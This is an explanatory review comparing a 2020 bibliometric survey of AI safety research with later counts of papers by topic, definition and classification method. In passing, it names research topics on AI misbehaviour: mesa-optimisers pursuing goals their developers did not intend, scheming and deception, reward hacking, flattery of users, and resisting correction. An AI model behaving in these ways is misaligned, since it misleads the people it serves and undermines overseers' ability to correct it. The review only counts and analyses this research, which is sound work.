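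The second premise applies to value alignment too. Nobody can guarantee that an agent is aligned, and the 2021 paper lists several reasons. One is that behaviour alone does not reveal what someone wants. A person who keeps losing to a child at chess may be a bad player trying to win or a good player letting the child win. A system that learned values by watching people would need further assumptions to tell which is true. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that complete safety cannot be proved in general, though probabilistic guarantees are possible. If so, the lack of a general guarantee is no reason to prefer alignment to other safeguards.

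They also think a safe system must keep people involved so that it can respond to new information about their preferences. Corrigibility, a system's willingness to accept correction, therefore seems to complement value alignment. The July argument gives good reason to think that safety will depend more on alignment as AI systems become more capable, but not enough to rank alignment above everything else.

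### The claim about policy

The survey words its claim about policy in three ways that mean different things. The abstract reports a "severe lack of research into concrete policies", the section on future research refers to a lack of policy suggestions, and the conclusion refers to a lack of concrete policies. Governments could adopt detailed rules that academics haven't written about, or adopt none of the many rules that academics propose.

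"AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens" also refers to "many papers related to AI governance", although its search found too few to rank the journals. This may mean many papers for such a young subject, or many that the search missed. In either case, the paper's complaint is about what the governance papers contain, which a keyword count can't measure. To test it, researchers would have to read a sample and decide which papers make a concrete proposal. They might count a proposal as concrete if it specifies who must do what, under what conditions, and what happens if they don't. They would also need to read reports from governments and research institutes, where many policy proposals appear.

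Juric and colleagues' own policy suggestions are also general. They want future policies to promote transparency, accountability, reliability, security and several other qualities in AI systems. They see regulation of AI research as a possible long-term approach if it doesn't restrict scientific progress. They think it could work globally only if the major AI research organisations agreed on it.

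### The other recommendations

The remaining recommendations come mostly from the earlier reviews that the authors cite. The broadest is to run more experiments, both in simulations and in the real world. Learning systems need a lot of data, and collecting it in the real world is too slow, so the authors wanted many varied simulated environments and benchmarks for building systems and testing their safety.

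"AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens" called for explainability researchers to agree on what counts as an explanation and to test whether people understand the explanations they receive. In adversarial robustness, no defence worked against every attack, and it was still unclear why adversarial examples exist or why an input that fools one model often fools another. For safe exploration, the paper suggested methods that detect and override dangerous actions before the agent can carry them out. In AI ethics, it recommended more work on people's trust in AI and on moral preferences, which vary around the world and change over time.

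The paper also called for safety measures that developers could easily build into their usual tools. It described as promising the use of virtual machines, which isolate a program from the rest of a computer, to run AI systems during development. For the longer term, it drew attention to mesa-optimisers, which are trained models that themselves search for ways to achieve a goal. That goal may differ from the one their developers trained them on, so developers would have to align two sets of goals. The paper noted, however, that nobody had yet shown that the idea mattered for AI systems in use at the time.

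## How does its picture compare with later counts of AI safety research?

Later studies agree that AI safety research kept growing after 2019, but their totals differ more than a hundredfold, mainly because they define the field differently. From 2016 to 2020, organisations with an explicit focus on the safety of very powerful AI produced about 360 papers and other formal publications on the subject. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) trained a machine learning model to find articles that fit a much broader definition. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 such articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. ETO calls these figures estimates because the model sometimes picks out irrelevant articles.

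ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* defines AI safety similarly to the 2020 survey. The ETO report's notable topics include algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning and data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from).

Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, searched titles, abstracts and keywords in Scopus for "AI safety" or "safe AI", the same phrases as in the 2020 survey's general query. They analysed 608 publications from 1995 to June 2025. Only about 112 of these appeared before 2021, whereas the 2020 survey's corpus, which ends in 2019, presumably held more than 3,000 papers. Azmi and colleagues may have left out some little-cited publications. Even so, most of the papers in the 2020 survey were probably not presented as AI safety research.

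Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, selected papers by reading them. In November 2023 they searched Scopus and Web of Science for titles, abstracts and authors' keywords that combined a term for AI with a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align" and a term for a stage in a system's life, such as "design" or "deploy". This produced 2,666 papers, and they found 117 more by following citations from 11 influential works. They kept 383, or 14%.

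That percentage does not estimate how much of the 2020 survey's corpus is relevant to AI safety, because the query was deliberately broad and "robust" is a common word in statistics. The exclusion rules are more informative. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh dropped papers that did not state a need for safe AI as a motivation, and papers useful only in one specialised application. Many of the fuzzy-systems papers in the 2020 survey's corpus would probably be excluded under both rules.

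Citations offer another way to find papers that don't use the expected words. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, started with clusters of papers closely linked by citations. They dropped clusters in which less than 40% of a sample seemed relevant, which left 15,197 papers in eight clusters. These covered robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system learns what its objective should be.

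### Counting with language models

The most detailed recent count is *Whose Safety?*, in which Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro examined whether AI safety research addresses harm to Black people. They used language models to classify, by title and abstract, 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics from 2020 to 2025. Unlike a keyword search, a language model can use context to distinguish the alignment of an AI system from the alignment of two images.

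Silva and Oduro deliberately chose a narrow definition of safety: research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They treated discrimination and loss of privacy as ethics, and put most work on explaining narrower models, or making them robust, in a separate class for reliability and explainability. The classification had two stages:

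1. A quick first pass sorted all the papers. In doubtful cases the model chose safety or ethics, because the second stage could remove a wrong inclusion but could not recover a missed paper. This left 3,172 safety papers and 5,202 ethics papers.
2. A second pass, with longer instructions, judged how central the concern was to each paper. Silva and Oduro dropped papers that treated it as a side note, which left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

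The first stage favours recall and the second favours purity, so the researchers did not have to achieve both with a single query.

To check the results, they repeated both stages on samples with a language model from a different family. The two models agreed on whether to keep a paper in 98% of cases in the first stage and 85% in the second. Since some agreement happens by chance, Silva and Oduro also calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

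κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.89 for the first stage but only 0.46 for the second. Most papers passed the second stage, so the models would often have agreed by chance. With observed agreement of 85%, a kappa of 0.46 implies chance agreement of about 72%, since (0.85 − 0.72) ÷ (1 − 0.72) is roughly 0.46.

One of the two researchers then reviewed 131 cases where the models gave different labels, and chose the original model's label in 96 of them. This is much more checking than Juric and colleagues reported, but it cannot catch papers that both models mislabeled in the same way.

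Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 conference papers for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove papers whose main topic was neither. Of the 11,831 papers that matched a keyword, 6,442 remained. At FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, 97% of the matches remained, but at the language-processing conferences only 35% did. The share of keyword matches that are on topic can therefore vary greatly between sources, so the 2020 survey's share may have been lower outside Scopus.

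Roytburg and Miller also tested their keywords on 225 papers with known labels. The safety terms matched about 91% of the safety papers, but also 41% of the papers they should have excluded. The 91% probably overstates recall, because the safety papers came from the same surveys as the keywords.

Roytburg and Miller include robustness and explainability in safety, as Juric and colleagues did. Silva and Oduro compared their own classification with Roytburg and Miller's on 4,317 shared papers. Their first stage had put only 27% of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers in the safety class, 31% in reliability and explainability, and 32% in general machine learning. On ethics, the two classifications agreed for 81% of the papers.

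| Count | Period | What it counts | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Up to November 2023 | Papers with a stated need for safe AI | 383 |
| Azmi and colleagues | 1995 to June 2025 | Publications that use "AI safety" or "safe AI" | 608 |
| *Whose Safety?* | 2020–2025 | Safety of highly capable systems, at ten conferences | 2,182 |
| Roytburg and Miller | 2020–2025 | Technical safety including explainability, at twelve conferences; leaves out 609 papers that mix safety and ethics | 2,874 |
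| Toner and Acharya | Up to 2021 | Eight clusters on robustness, interpretability and reward learning | 15,197 |
| ETO | 2018–2023 | Anything commonly linked to AI safety | About 45,000 |

### Growth in papers and growth in share

Besides raw counts like those in the 2020 survey, Silva and Oduro give the share of papers, meaning safety papers divided by all the papers that the same conferences accepted that year:

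| | 2020 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 6,946 | 20,160 | 2.9 times |
| Safety papers | 34 | 1,282 | 38 times |
| Safety share | 0.5% | 6.4% | 13 times |
| Ethics papers | 318 | 1,213 | 3.8 times |
| Ethics share | 4.6% | 6.0% | 1.3 times |

The number of safety papers grew 38-fold because the total number of papers at these conferences grew about 2.9-fold and safety's share of them grew about 13-fold. The number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled, but mostly because the conferences had grown. The multiples for safety are imprecise because they start from only 34 papers. If ten of those had been misclassified, the number of safety papers would have grown 53-fold instead of 38-fold.

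In ETO's broad counts, safety research grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023, roughly quadrupling, but it made up about 2% of AI research both in that period and in 2017 to 2022. These periods overlap by five years, so the rounded figures could hide a modest rise, but they don't show the surge in share that Silva and Oduro found. The 2020 survey also used a broad definition, so much of the growth it found may have come from the expansion of AI research in general.

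National figures in ETO's Research Almanac imply a total of about 56,000 articles for 2019 to 2024. Output grew by 66% in the United States, 365% in China and 1,481% in India, though the United States still published the most.

At Silva and Oduro's ten conferences, the biggest rise in safety's share of papers up to 2024 came between 2023 and 2024, well after the 2020 survey, when the number of safety papers grew from 160 to 580. So few papers met the narrow definition in 2020 that the growth Juric and colleagues reported must have come mainly from other kinds of research, unless a great deal of work on highly capable systems appeared elsewhere.

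### Interpretability still leads, with a different meaning

Interpretability is the largest safety topic in *Whose Safety?*, with 761 of the 2,182 papers. This gives little support to the 2020 survey's finding about explainability, because the two results mostly concern different research. Silva and Oduro counted interpretability as safety if it gave general insight into how models represent information or reason. They classed explanations for people affected by a decision as ethics, and explanations of narrow models as reliability. Few of the papers on fuzzy systems would have counted as safety.

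The older kind of explainability research continues. Among the shared papers that Roytburg and Miller labelled as explainability, Silva and Oduro put 45% in the reliability class and 19% in safety. So the change in what "interpretability" means is partly a change in what researchers count as safety research.

Toner and Acharya found robustness ahead of interpretability, with 6,154 papers in three clusters compared with 5,004 in two. Of the interpretability papers, 1,483 were in a cluster on extracting decision rules from neural networks. Toner and Acharya suggest that European interest in interpretability may be partly due to the EU's 2016 data protection law, which some people read as giving a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Juric and colleagues had attributed the growth of safety research mainly to new applications.

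Interpretability, counted together with a small amount of work on monitoring, also fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, according to Silva and Oduro. The number of these papers rose from about 19 to more than 400, but research on attacking and restraining language models grew faster.

Juric and colleagues were concerned about false explanations, and the field now has common terms for this concern. Roytburg and Miller's search terms include "AI deception" and "unfaithful reasoning". But Silva and Oduro found only 14 papers mainly about scheming and deception.

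### Alignment has become a major topic

Juric and colleagues described value alignment as fast-growing but small. Silva and Oduro found 398 papers on alignment training. Among safety topics, only interpretability and red-teaming, in which researchers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, had more. Another 113 papers were about scalable oversight, the supervision problem that amplification, reward modelling and debate were designed to solve.

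The match with value alignment is loose, however. Silva and Oduro place alignment training under "Capability Control & Unlearning", and unlearning means removing information from a trained model, so some of these papers may be more about preventing particular outputs than giving a system human values. Agent foundations, the most theoretical part of alignment research, fell from 18% of safety papers to less than 1%.

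AI companies contributed to the shift towards alignment. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,178 safety and reliability papers that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies increasingly focused on alignment and on testing models before release. Research on bias came mainly from universities.

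Strauss and colleagues collected papers and research posts from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI, so they could include work that a Scopus search would miss. They could not include research that companies keep private, and they mention reports that Google DeepMind may be publishing less for competitive reasons. In 2020, Juric and colleagues mentioned only security as a reason for withholding work.

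### Robustness, fairness and the small topics

Research on adversarial robustness has partly moved from image classifiers to language models. Toner and Acharya's largest cluster, with 4,406 papers, was almost entirely about adversarial examples, the classic case being altered photographs. *Whose Safety?* counts robustness research as safety only if it concerns language models or AI agents. Silva and Oduro found 127 such papers and 422 on red-teaming.

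The 2020 survey also had no query for noise and outliers, the most common risk in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review. Papers on this risk deal with problems such as mislabelled training data and corrupted inputs.

The later count differs most from the 2020 survey on fairness, where the survey reported only slight growth. Silva and Oduro found 1,778 papers on fairness and discrimination, more than twice as many as on interpretability, and 949 on privacy. The 2020 survey includes both fairness and privacy in AI safety. Its narrow search query for fairness probably explains part of the difference. Explainability, broadly defined, could still have more papers than fairness, because Silva and Oduro do not say how many papers are in their reliability class.

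Reward hacking and interruptibility still appear to be small topics in formal publications:

- Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted their papers into eight types of risk. The rarest was undesirable behaviour, for which one of their two examples is a paper on corrigibility.
- Strauss and colleagues found about 22 papers on a group of behavioural topics that includes reward hacking, flattery of users, persuasion and addictive features.
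- Silva and Oduro found two papers on control, which aims to prevent harm even from a system that is trying to cause it.

None of these counts includes posts on forums such as LessWrong, so they share one of the 2020 survey's main blind spots.

Later work also makes it seem less natural to treat ethics as a branch of AI safety, as the 2020 survey did. Roytburg and Miller mapped collaborations among 4,564 authors who had at least two papers in their collection. They found that 83% of the links joined authors from the same community, either safety or ethics, and that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the two communities. The communities also write about different things. In Silva and Oduro's count, 78% of ethics abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 11% of safety abstracts.

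### Policy research and actual policies

Policy papers are rare at the conferences covered by *Whose Safety?*. Silva and Oduro classed 28 papers as technical governance and policy, and another 183, under ethics, as governance and law, which together make up 0.3% of all the papers. But many policy researchers publish in law and social science journals or in reports from research institutes, so this share is a poor measure of the total amount of policy research. The company data are more informative about priorities. Strauss and colleagues found that AI companies consistently gave little attention to policy and governance.

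The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires transparency, human oversight and accountability in high-risk systems, as Azmi and colleagues note. In 2025 the governors of California and New York signed laws on frontier AI, the most capable models. The 2020 survey's complaint about a lack of concrete policies is therefore out of date, at least in these places, but its claim about a lack of research remains untested.

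### Use of the survey by later researchers

Several later studies that counted AI safety papers made no use of the 2020 survey by Juric and colleagues. Silva and Oduro do not cite it, nor do Roytburg and Miller. Strauss and colleagues list five important works on classifying AI research, including Toner and Acharya's, but not the 2020 survey. Azmi and colleagues, who also searched Scopus by keyword, write that very few bibliometric studies had systematically analysed AI safety, and their review of earlier work does not mention the survey. This may be partly because the survey presents its yearly counts as graphs, which makes the data hard to extend or compare with newer figures.
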